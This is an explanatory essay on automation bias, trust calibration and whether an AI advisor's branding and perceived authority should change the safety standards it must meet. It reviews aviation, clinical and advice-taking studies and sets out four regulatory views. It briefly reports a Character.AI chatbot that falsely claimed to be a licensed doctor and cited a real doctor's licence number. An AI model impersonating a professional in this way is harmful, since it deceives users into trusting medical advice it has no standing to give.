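# How an AI system's presentation and perceived authority should bear on safety standards

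## Automation bias, trust calibration and the question about authority

People ask AI systems medical, legal and technical questions every day, and some of the answers are wrong. How much harm a wrong answer does depends partly on whether the reader acts on it, which may depend on what the reader thinks the system is. Suppose a parent asks how much liquid painkiller to give a small child, and the reply names twice the safe dose. The parent may be more likely to give that dose if the reply comes from a "clinical assistant" with the logo of the family's hospital than if the same words come from an unnamed chatbot on a plain web page. Developers, regulators and courts all set safety standards, which limit the false or harmful outputs a system may produce. The dispute is over whether the hospital's assistant should have to meet a stricter standard than the chatbot.

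Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) discuss systems like the hospital's assistant in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They define such an advisor as any AI system that an organisation offers through its own channels, or that users reasonably take to give information on its behalf. They reviewed research on how people deal with wrong answers from AI, found few direct studies of these advisors, and describe the effect of a branded interface as understudied. The parent's greater readiness therefore remains a plausible hypothesis.

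### Claims, perceptions and behaviour

Deployment framing is everything that tells users what a system is and how far to trust it. It includes the system's name and marketing. The name "clinical assistant" implies more expertise than "chatbot", and advertising can imply more still. A persona or credential is also part of the framing, as when the opening message introduces the system as a pharmacist. Backing from an institution such as a hospital gives the system some of that institution's authority. Tone also affects how far users trust the system, and may be flatly assertive or full of hedges. Screen design determines where the answer appears, whether sources appear beside it, and whether the user sees a disclaimer, a general notice that the system may be wrong or does not replace a professional.

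A maker can change most of these layers without changing the model. Tone is a partial exception, since some of it comes from training. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models imitate experts through citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing. This can strengthen perceived authority, the degree to which users believe a system knows better than they do on the matter at hand. So the unnamed chatbot on its plain page has a framing too. Since no version is neutral, comparing it with the hospital's assistant means comparing weaker signals of authority with stronger ones.

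A maker's claims, users' perceptions and users' behaviour are separate matters, each with its own kind of evidence. The claims are in writing, and lawyers often use labels and promotional material to determine a product's intended purpose, the legal term for the use its maker claims for it. Researchers have to ask users how much authority they perceive in a system, but can observe behaviour in what users accept, check and act on. Users may treat a system as a doctor even though its maker claims nothing about medicine, and patients may routinely look up a hospital assistant's answers elsewhere even if the hospital claims a great deal for it.

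Blanchard and colleagues further divide the user's response into scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect the decision. A parent may doubt the dose, look at the bottle, misread the label and give the medicine anyway. Nearly every study in their review measured reliance, but few measured the scepticism and verification that come before it.

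### Where the research began

Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided human interaction with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped, and false alarms often cause it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects human performance, which can promote both misuse and disuse. In this framework, the people who build and install a system are therefore partly responsible for over-reliance on it.

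Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had a computerised aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not fully reliable but that the gauges and map were always right.

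On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these, against 0.18 for students with only the instruments. Missing something because the machine did not report it is an error of omission. On six other events the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six. Following a machine's directive without checking it, or against other evidence, is an error of commission. Chatbot users can make an error of commission by following a wrong dose the chatbot gives, or an error of omission by missing a dangerous drug interaction it fails to mention.

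Skitka and colleagues reported that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, which was true on the events that the aid missed. Over all 100 events, though, the aided group responded correctly to 88.67 on average and the unaided group to 83.68, because the aid helped when it was right. Anything that makes people follow a system more readily, including a grander name, could likewise improve their responses when the system is right and worsen them when it is wrong. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no significant difference in either kind of error between pairs and students who worked alone.

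Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches the system's reliability. A well-calibrated person accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Much of the vocabulary comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They treat reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust that exceeds what a system can do is overtrust and may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short is distrust and may lead to disuse.

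They add two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust changes as capability changes, so a person with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally. Specificity is the extent to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A hospital's logo covers the whole assistant, so it gives the parent no way to judge answers about children's doses separately from answers about visiting hours, which may be excellent.

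### Measuring reliance

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Let *a* be the share of the right answers that a user accepts, and *r* the share of the wrong answers that the user accepts. Three users might behave as follows.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | *a* | *r* | *a* − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
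| User B | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| User C | 62 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 78 | 0.78 | 0.8 | about 0 |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and *r* measures it. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output, which A and B both do a tenth of the time (1 − *a*). But A accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, while B catches most of the errors. The difference *a* − *r* measures how well each person tells correct answers from wrong ones. It is 0 for A and 0.6 for B, and would be 1 for somebody who accepted every correct answer and no wrong one.

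A figure for overall trust or acceptance hides the difference. A's total of 90 and B's of 78 suggest only a mild difference in enthusiasm, and C has the same total as B despite accepting answers with hardly any regard to whether they are right. The measure *a* − *r* also has a limitation, because it treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. When the answer concerns a child's medicine, one error may be much worse than the other, so *a* and *r* need to be recorded as well.

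Researchers have only partly settled on such measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 measured over-reliance separately and 8 measured under-reliance. Eight of the 22 reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not distinguish agreement with correct advice from agreement with incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) makes that distinction, and separates following the advice from overriding it in each case.

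Acceptance is also not quite the same as reliance. If the parent already had the right dose in mind, agreement with the assistant is no evidence of its influence. The measures in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the advice. In the flight experiment, the aided students responded correctly to 83.03 of the 88 events on which the aid was right, so *a* was about 0.94, compared with an *r* of 0.65 for its wrong directives. But students with no aid got 71.85 of the same 88 right, or 0.82, so most of the agreement measured by *a* would have occurred anyway.

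*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds this condition into its formal definition of reliance level, which is the probability that a person goes with the AI, given that the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own. The framework compares three scores. *R* is the best expected score that a perfectly rational person could reach by choosing between the two recommendations. *M* is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the participants do but picks the occasions perfectly. *P* is the participants' actual score. *R* − *M* is then the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *M* − *P* is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. The paper divides both losses by the most that combining human and AI could add to the score of the better of the two alone. An authoritative name could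 make people follow a system more often or make them worse at judging when to follow it, and the remedies might differ.

When the answer is a number, people can also go part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A nurse who first estimates 40 milligrams, reads advice of 80 and settles on 60 has moved 20 of the 40 milligrams toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight can fall below 0 or above 1 and is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, someone who moves from 79 to 82 after reading advice of 80 has a weight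 of 3.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. The weight of advice was 0.45 among people who believed that an algorithm had produced the figure and 0.30 among those who believed that it came from other participants. So a description alone can change how far people move toward advice. In this case the true answer was 164 pounds, so people did better to move further, but whether a high weight of advice is good or bad depends on whether the advice is right.

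All of this works best when somebody can mark the answer right or wrong, which is easier for a dose than for advice about a marriage or a career. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation with a chatbot may run over many turns and produce text that is partly right, and that the user may accept some claims and not others.

### Why stated trust is a poor stand-in for behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than observing what they do, and their answers have some value. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, cites a three-item trust scale whose scores changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. On Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but whether people act on their intentions depends on circumstances. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time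 to switch it on. Drawing on later work, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also reports that self-reported trust does not reliably predict behaviour.

Students and pilots in flight simulators often followed wrong automated advice even though they did not fully trust the source. Skitka's students guessed that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94, yet they followed about two in three of its wrong directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, but later wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

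People can say they distrust AI and still use it a lot, for ordinary reasons. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science. The students doubted AI's competence but relied on it heavily because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them for asking. They trusted their human teachers more but avoided consulting them. Eight interviews based on self-report cannot show how common this is, but they suggest why reliance might not follow trust.

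A hospital's logo could therefore raise the trust that parents report without changing their behaviour, or change their behaviour without affecting the trust they report. To learn whether the logo makes a wrong dose more dangerous, researchers need to measure whether *r* rises and what happens to *a* at the same time. That requires trials that give people wrong advice and record what they do with it, rather than a survey. Two systems may produce the same errors equally often, yet people may act on more of them when the system carries a hospital's name. Even if trials showed a clear rise in *r*, policymakers would still have to decide whether the permitted rate of false or harmful output should depend on the framing.

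## Four views on whether presentation should change the standard

If a hospital's name did make parents act on wrong doses more often, lawyers, legislators, philosophers and AI companies would disagree about what the hospital owes those parents. Most of their arguments fit one of four views.

| View | What sets the limit | What it means for the two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | The expertise the maker claims | The hospital's assistant must make fewer errors than the chatbot |
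| Single standard | Foreseeable use and the severity of the harm | Both must meet the same limit on wrong doses |
| Matched presentation | Tested reliability limits what the maker may claim | The hospital must show that the assistant is good at doses or stop calling it clinical |
| Disclosure | The user's own judgement, after a warning | Both must warn the parent, who then decides |

### Claimed authority

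The case for a stricter standard starts with arithmetic. Imagine that a system answers 1,000 questions about doses and gets 20 wrong. If parents accept 30 per cent of the wrong answers, they give six wrong doses. If a clinical name raises that share to 60 per cent, they give twelve, and the maker would have to halve the errors to get back to six. In general:

expected harm per answer = error rate × *r* × harm from an accepted error

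An equal limit on errors therefore permits unequal harm whenever people accept one system's errors more often.

Supporters add that the maker chose the name and profits from the trust it attracts, so a patient who believed the marketing was doing roughly what the maker wanted. MedCity News (2026) reports a prediction that courts are unlikely to put much blame on patients for trusting a tool presented as authoritative.

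Kristen Gonzalez, a New York state senator, argues in *Don't let AI chatbots pretend to be doctors and lawyers* (City & State New York, 2026) that a company should face claims for damages when its chatbot impersonates a doctor and makes someone sick, because a person who did the same would face criminal liability. She cites a November 2025 test by the television station NBC4, which sought medical advice from a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Despite a disclaimer on display, the chatbot claimed to be a licensed doctor and gave a false name with a real Californian doctor's licence number.

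In *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice*, the law professor Claudia Haupt gives the comparison a firmer basis. Patients and clients lack the professional's knowledge, so they cannot easily judge the advice they get. The law protects them by requiring professionals to be licensed, imposing duties of loyalty and care, and allowing patients to sue over bad advice. Haupt argues that the listener's interest in accurate advice is the same whether a person or a machine gives it, and quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who would hold the maker of a diagnostic device to the standard of the physician it replaces. Haupt also acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since the threat of discipline can change a doctor's behaviour but not a program's, and it is unclear what the standard of care should be once AI diagnoses better than doctors do.

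Another difficulty is that the law restricts both who may use a professional's title and who may do a professional's work. Haupt's argument rests mainly on the second restriction. If doing the work triggers the rule, it applies equally to the unnamed chatbot that recommends a dose and to the clinical assistant, regardless of name.

Gonzalez's own bill, *S7263* (New York State Senate, 2025), has this ambiguity. She says a chatbot could still give medical or legal advice as long as it did not present itself as a licensed professional. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company, disputes that reading in *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). He points out that the operative clause covers any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, even if the chatbot makes no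 false claim about itself. On his reading, the bill regulates what chatbots do, not only how they present themselves.

The arithmetic also leaves out right answers, which parents may accept more often when the system has a clinical name. The case for a stricter limit is strongest where a wrong answer does far more harm than a right one does good, or where the name raises *r* more than *a*.

### A single standard for the same use

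Supporters of a single standard argue that a wrong dose does a child the same damage when the parent gets it from the unnamed chatbot. If makers can foresee that people will ask a general chatbot about medicines, a modest name gives them little excuse for a higher error rate. Stephen Gilbert, a professor at TU Dresden, took a similar position early on. TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots* (2023) reports that he called for regulators to approve AI chatbots as medical devices.

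They also worry that if a bold claim brings a stricter limit, a maker can escape the limit by dropping the claim and keeping the product. In *The Urgent Problem of Regulating AI in Medicine* (proto.life, 2023), the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou describes apps that perform essentially diagnostic tasks despite disclaimers that they are not diagnostic devices. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, published a similar complaint about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI markets for health questions but says is not a diagnostic tool. *Your Doctor Has a Fiduciary Duty to You. ChatGPT Doesn’t* (CAFE) adds that such statements do not determine how people use a product that is fluent, personalised and always available.

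In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) set out a standard close to this view. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as such. An evaluator would first judge how likely a statement is to be false, and then whether the system could have known this, given its information and the abilities of comparable systems.

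The test deliberately ignores how any particular listener reacts. Evans and colleagues considered a standard based on harm, but tracing what happened after a statement takes a lot of work, and some people never find out they were deceived. Under their test, "give 10 millilitres" is the same violation on the hospital's page as on the plain page.

Their limit can still vary. They expect users to want stricter truthfulness from a system that gives legal information than from one that recommends television programmes, and they would raise the requirements as AI improves. Where a falsehood could do very great harm, they would demand a minimum level of truthfulness even if this kept AI out of that use for a time. They also consider one part of presentation, how confidently a statement is made, but not the product's name. A claim that is more than 50 per cent likely to be true may still be a violation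 if the system expresses much more confidence than that.

Evans and colleagues accept the main premise of the claimed-authority view. They write that people who trust AI will make high-stakes decisions without checking, so rare falsehoods could do large-scale harm. But they think total harm would probably still fall if falsehoods became rarer. To deal with the remaining danger, they would add safeguards or independent checks wherever the stakes are high, regardless of what the system's maker claims.

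Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, give authority more weight. They propose a legal duty to minimise "careless speech", meaning text that answers a factual question, comes across as authoritative, objective or factually correct, and has at least one of several defects. These include false statements, missing context, one-sided sources, references that do not support the text and no sign of uncertainty.

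That definition seems to require authoritative presentation, but a footnote sets the threshold low. Text qualifies if an average user would reasonably take it as truthful because of its form and content, and factual claims without any signal of doubt normally meet this test. Most fluent chatbot answers would qualify even without a logo or title. The duty would also cover makers of both general-purpose and specialised models. In practice, the proposal is close to a single standard, although its justification is that people take confident text for truth.

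Wachter and colleagues want a broad duty because their main concern is subtle errors, which mislead individuals and gradually degrade shared knowledge. The duty would require makers to align their models with reliable and varied sources, report on how they do it, and involve the public. Wachter and colleagues found few such duties in existing EU law, and most apply only to particular sectors or professions. The precedent they find most promising is a 2013 German ruling on Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. The court accepted that users expect suggestions to have a real connection to their query, even though the software drew on earlier searches and was not designed to establish facts. But Google had to act only after being told of a problem, so the ruling falls short of a general duty to prevent errors.

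A single standard also has drawbacks. If a hospital's name greatly increases *r*, one limit for both systems will be either too lax for the hospital's assistant or stricter than the plain chatbot needs. Regulators would also have to decide which uses of a general-purpose system are foreseeable, which is difficult because people ask such systems about almost everything.

### When deference is reasonable

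All four views assume something about when a parent should defer to a machine. Philosophers discuss this in terms of epistemic authority, meaning authority about what to believe. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, under which A is an epistemic authority for B in some domain if B correctly believes that A is able and willing to help B reach the truth there, because A is in a much better position to know. Since the belief has to be correct, the perceived authority that a logo can produce does not by itself make a system an epistemic authority.

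Linda Zagzebski defends preemptionism, the view that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. Its main support is an argument from track records. Suppose an assistant gets 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, a parent gets 70 per cent right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the assistant will be right on 27 of those. A parent who always defers is right 90 per cent of the time, while one who overrides the assistant in a random half of the disagreements is right only 80 per cent of the time. Overriding helps only if the parent can tell when the assistant is wrong.

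Lange thinks that some AI systems may qualify as authorities, but he rejects preemptionism for them, the view that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasoning. A strong record can make a system look infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered everything they know. AI systems also lack some of the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that help people notice when a human expert is beyond their expertise. And a doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained output is left without reasons for their conclusion.

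On Lange's alternative, the system's output is one reason among others. A user should withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user should defer. A parent can apply some of these tests. The dose on the bottle's label may differ from the assistant's, or the parent may know that the child was born early when the assistant lacks that information. But only the hospital is likely to know whether anyone tested the assistant on children's doses, or how often it has made the same mistake. A parent can therefore defer reasonably, on the evidence available, and still be badly wrong. Almost anyone would question an instruction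 to take 4,000 pills a day, but twice the normal dose may look ordinary.

Other philosophers doubt that AI can have this standing. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models cannot be epistemic authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. If this is right, presenting one as a medical authority misleads people even when most of its answers are correct. That favours rules on presentation. But if Lange is right that some systems deserve deference, a rule that made every system look doubtful would lead people to reject good advice.

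### Matched presentation

A third approach regulates what makers say about their chatbots rather than how many errors the chatbots make. Roberts proposes a narrow version that would prohibit chatbots from falsely claiming a licence, falsely asserting that a human professional has reviewed an answer, or using protected titles in ways likely to mislead. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026), also supports the aim of preventing fraudulent impersonation but opposes the bill as drafted. The advantage of such a law is that a court can usually establish whether a chatbot has a licence, which is easier than measuring how much authority users perceive.

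A broader version would require a system's claims and design to match its demonstrated reliability. A hospital could call its assistant "clinical" only after testing it on the clinical questions that parents ask. If it did well on visiting hours and badly on children's doses, the screen would have to make the difference clear. This would make parents' trust more specific, in Lee and See's sense, and give them some of the information they need to apply Lange's tests.

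Parts of *Truthful AI* support this approach. Evans and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could certify systems as truthful, and a developer could display a certificate only if its system met the standard. They would also allow a system to make almost any claim if it expressed enough doubt, but would treat overconfident claims on unsettled questions as negligent. For example, a system could say that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment much and that many people disagree, but it could not say without qualification that the laws have no effect on employment.

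Matched presentation does not stop a system from recommending a wrong dose, and people might follow a poor system's advice even if its maker described it accurately. Matching is also harder for a chatbot than for a printed label, because the chatbot produces part of its own presentation as it talks. The Character.AI chatbot claimed in conversation to be licensed, so a maker would have to control outputs as well as advertising.

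### Disclosure and the user's judgement

AI companies take something like the disclosure view in their own notices. Wachter and colleagues set several of these beside the companies' descriptions of their products. Microsoft offered Bing users "an actual answer" and compared Bing to a research assistant, while another page told them to "use your own judgement and double check the facts". By May 2024, OpenAI's notice said ChatGPT could make mistakes and suggested checking important information. Wachter and colleagues regard such notices as weak and easy to miss, given how strongly the marketing and the confident tone encourage trust.

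The view has a better argument than the notices suggest, which is that users often know things about the stakes that the maker does not. The same question about a medicine may come from a parent about to give a dose, a student revising for an exam or a novelist. A warning lets each of them decide how carefully to check the answer, whereas a strict limit on errors may lead the maker to refuse all three.

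Refusals do the most harm to people who cannot get help elsewhere. Roberts predicts that providers facing liability would disable features that come close to legal help, and that this would hurt people who represent themselves in court because they cannot afford a lawyer. Gonzalez also acknowledges that people often turn to chatbots because professionals are too expensive or too busy, though she concludes that the tools need regulation. Without an imperfect answer, these users may get no answer at all, so a fair comparison would count the harm from missing advice as well as from wrong advice.

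Another risk of strict limits, which Evans and colleagues consider, is that developers would surround every statement with caveats that users would ignore, as they ignore terms of service. They expect competition to limit this because people prefer systems that speak plainly. Their expectation depends on users being able to tell which plain-spoken systems are also accurate.

*To protect consumers, regulate AI chatbots* (Politics at NYU, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that few people would take ChatGPT for anything but sophisticated technology, and that the New York bill could invite baseless claims from users who knew what it was. This argument addresses concerns about impersonation better than concerns about over-reliance. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew their aid was a fallible machine but still followed most of its wrong directives.

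### Which views fit together

A single standard can set a minimum for every maker, with further duties for those who claim more. Every system that answers questions about medicines would have to meet a basic limit on wrong doses, and the hospital's assistant would have to do better. This removes much of the problem with fine print, because a maker that dropped a claim would still have to meet the minimum. Rules on presentation can be added to the same minimum, and *Truthful AI* comes close to that combination.

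Claimed authority and matched presentation are easy to confuse because both let a maker avoid a burden by claiming less. They differ when an honest maker has a mediocre product. Suppose a hospital accurately advertises a "clinical assistant that gets 95 per cent of dosing questions right". The hospital satisfies matched presentation because its claim matches the product. Under claimed authority, it may still fall short of the professional standard, because a professional cannot excuse a negligent mistake by publishing an error rate.

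Warnings can accompany any of the other rules, but a conflict arises when a warning is meant to replace them. The New York bill requires a notice that the chatbot is not human, but according to *New York’s chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor, threatening AI providers* (PPC Land), giving that notice does not by itself protect the company from liability. Someone who thinks a clear warning should be enough would reject that clause, because they believe an adult who has read the warning has accepted the risk.

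### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement depends on how people behave, including whether they over-rely on AI even when nothing about it suggests special authority. If *r* is already high for a plain chatbot, the case for a single standard is stronger, because the plain chatbot needs a limit too and there is less room for a grander name to make things worse. If people catch most errors from a plain system, disclosure looks more reasonable for that system, and a stricter rule for systems that seem authoritative becomes worth considering.

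The case for that stricter rule depends on whether names and labels change what people do. A large rise in *r* under a clinical name or a hospital's logo would support the claimed-authority view and give regulators a reason to police misleading names. If *a* rose as much or more, the name might do more good than harm, and the case would depend on how serious the errors were. If neither changed, that would support a single standard or disclosure. Official framing might also make people more careful, and a stricter limit on official-looking systems would then burden the ones that users already check most.

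The choice of remedy also depends on which parts of the design matter. If titles and credentials have the largest effect, a narrow law like the one Roberts proposes would cover most of the problem. If tone, length or placement on the screen matters more, neither that law nor a stricter standard only for makers who claim expertise would address it, and the broader form of matched presentation would be better. If no design choice makes much difference, regulators would do better to limit the errors themselves.

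The case for disclosure depends mainly on whether warnings reduce *r* without reducing *a* by a similar amount. Such a warning would help people reject wrong answers and keep the right ones, as supporters of disclosure promise. If it lowered both equally, people would lose good advice along with bad. If it changed neither, it would give the maker a legal defence without protecting the parent any further, which would strengthen the case for any of the other three views.

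Finally, regulators would have to administer a limit that depends on reliance. If they can measure *r* for a product in normal use, and makers cannot easily manipulate the result, they could apply a stricter limit wherever a presentation demonstrably makes people accept more errors. This would give the claimed-authority view a factual basis, since the limit would depend on a claim's effect instead of its wording. If the measurements vary too much between users and tasks, a single standard based on use and severity would be more workable, perhaps with rules for checking a maker's claims against test results.

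## How far people follow wrong AI advice without any special framing

A stricter limit for systems that seem authoritative can prevent only the harm that those systems cause. Suppose that in a year hospital assistants recommend 200 wrong doses to parents and plain chatbots recommend 800. If parents act on half of the assistants' errors and 30 per cent of the chatbots', they give 100 wrong doses because of the assistants and 240 because of the chatbots. A rule that covered only the assistants would miss about 70 per cent of the harm. If parents acted on only 5 per cent of the chatbots' errors, the chatbots would cause 40 wrong doses and the rule would cover most of the harm. Where people already accept 60 per cent of a plain system's wrong answers, an authoritative name can raise the number they accept by at most two thirds.

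No experiment can remove framing completely. Most of the researchers below offered people ChatGPT, an unnamed AI tool or "an advisor", and ChatGPT already has a reputation. But these systems had no professional title or hospital logo, so they are closer to the plain chatbot than to the clinical assistant.

### Physicians and planted errors

Training in AI did not fully protect physicians from a chatbot's errors in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional references. Half of the physicians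 received error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group whose recommendations included planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the other. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

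Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the benefit of correct recommendations with the harm of wrong ones. If these physicians would have scored 75 per cent unaided, the planted errors lowered scores by about 2 points and the good advice raised them by about 10. If they would have scored 85 per cent unaided, the errors lowered scores by nearly 12 points and the good advice added nothing.

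In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Those totals include many cases in which the physician and the model agreed from the start. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, and the physician adopted the model's answer in 110 of them (64 per cent). In 48 cases the physician was right and the model was wrong, and the physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of them (35 per cent). These specialists could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent. The 35 per cent figure rests on few cases, and the sources on the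 screen influenced the physicians. They had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them harder to sway than somebody who asks a chatbot.

Radiologists in an earlier study did much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. This study also compares right advice with wrong advice, and because it began with ten correct suggestions, it is a poor guide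 to how people respond when they first use a system.

Two other studies suggest that the harm is real, though perhaps smaller in practice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with none. *Black Box Warning*, a review on infectious diseases, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent.

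### Whether people defer to machines in particular

Qazi and colleagues interpret their result as automation bias. According to the registration text in Veeva's clinical-trials listing, *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, they planned from the start to treat a larger gap in scores as a stronger bias. They have since tested a nudge to reduce the bias on 72 physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information and not a special deference to machines. If they are right, the physicians might have done just as badly after a colleague's wrong suggestion.

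To separate the two explanations, researchers would need another group that received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, from what appeared to be a human consultant. A larger fall in scores under the AI label would be evidence of special deference to AI, while an equal fall would support Zwaan and colleagues' explanation. Comparing both groups with one that received no recommendations would show how much harm the wrong information did under each label.

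In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians accurate and inaccurate advice about X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human. Radiologists performed about 40 per cent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine about 38 per cent better. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy, although the radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI.

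Other comparisons of labels are broadly consistent with this. In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave laypeople identical advice labeled as human or AI, and the plot of their data in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows similar changes in belief under both labels. The exception is *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used the X-rays from Gaube's study. Physicians in the follow-up diagnosed more accurately when the advice was labeled as AI. All the advice they received was correct, so the follow-up cannot show whether an AI label also makes people accept more errors.

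Older research gave reasons to expect a difference in either direction. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people trust a computer less than its performance deserves. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in the weight-guessing study described earlier. Both may occur, since people seem less willing to forgive a machine's error than the same error by a person, and so might prefer an algorithm until they see it fail.

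Chatbots complicate the comparison because they also argue for their answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard questions about science, logic and probability with "an advisor", which was either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers told each advisor which answer to argue for. GPT-5 got people to choose its assigned answer in 83 per cent of discussions, and human advisors did so in 65 per cent. On the last question, when the assigned answer was false, GPT-5 succeeded in 63 per cent of discussions and human advisors in 33 per cent.

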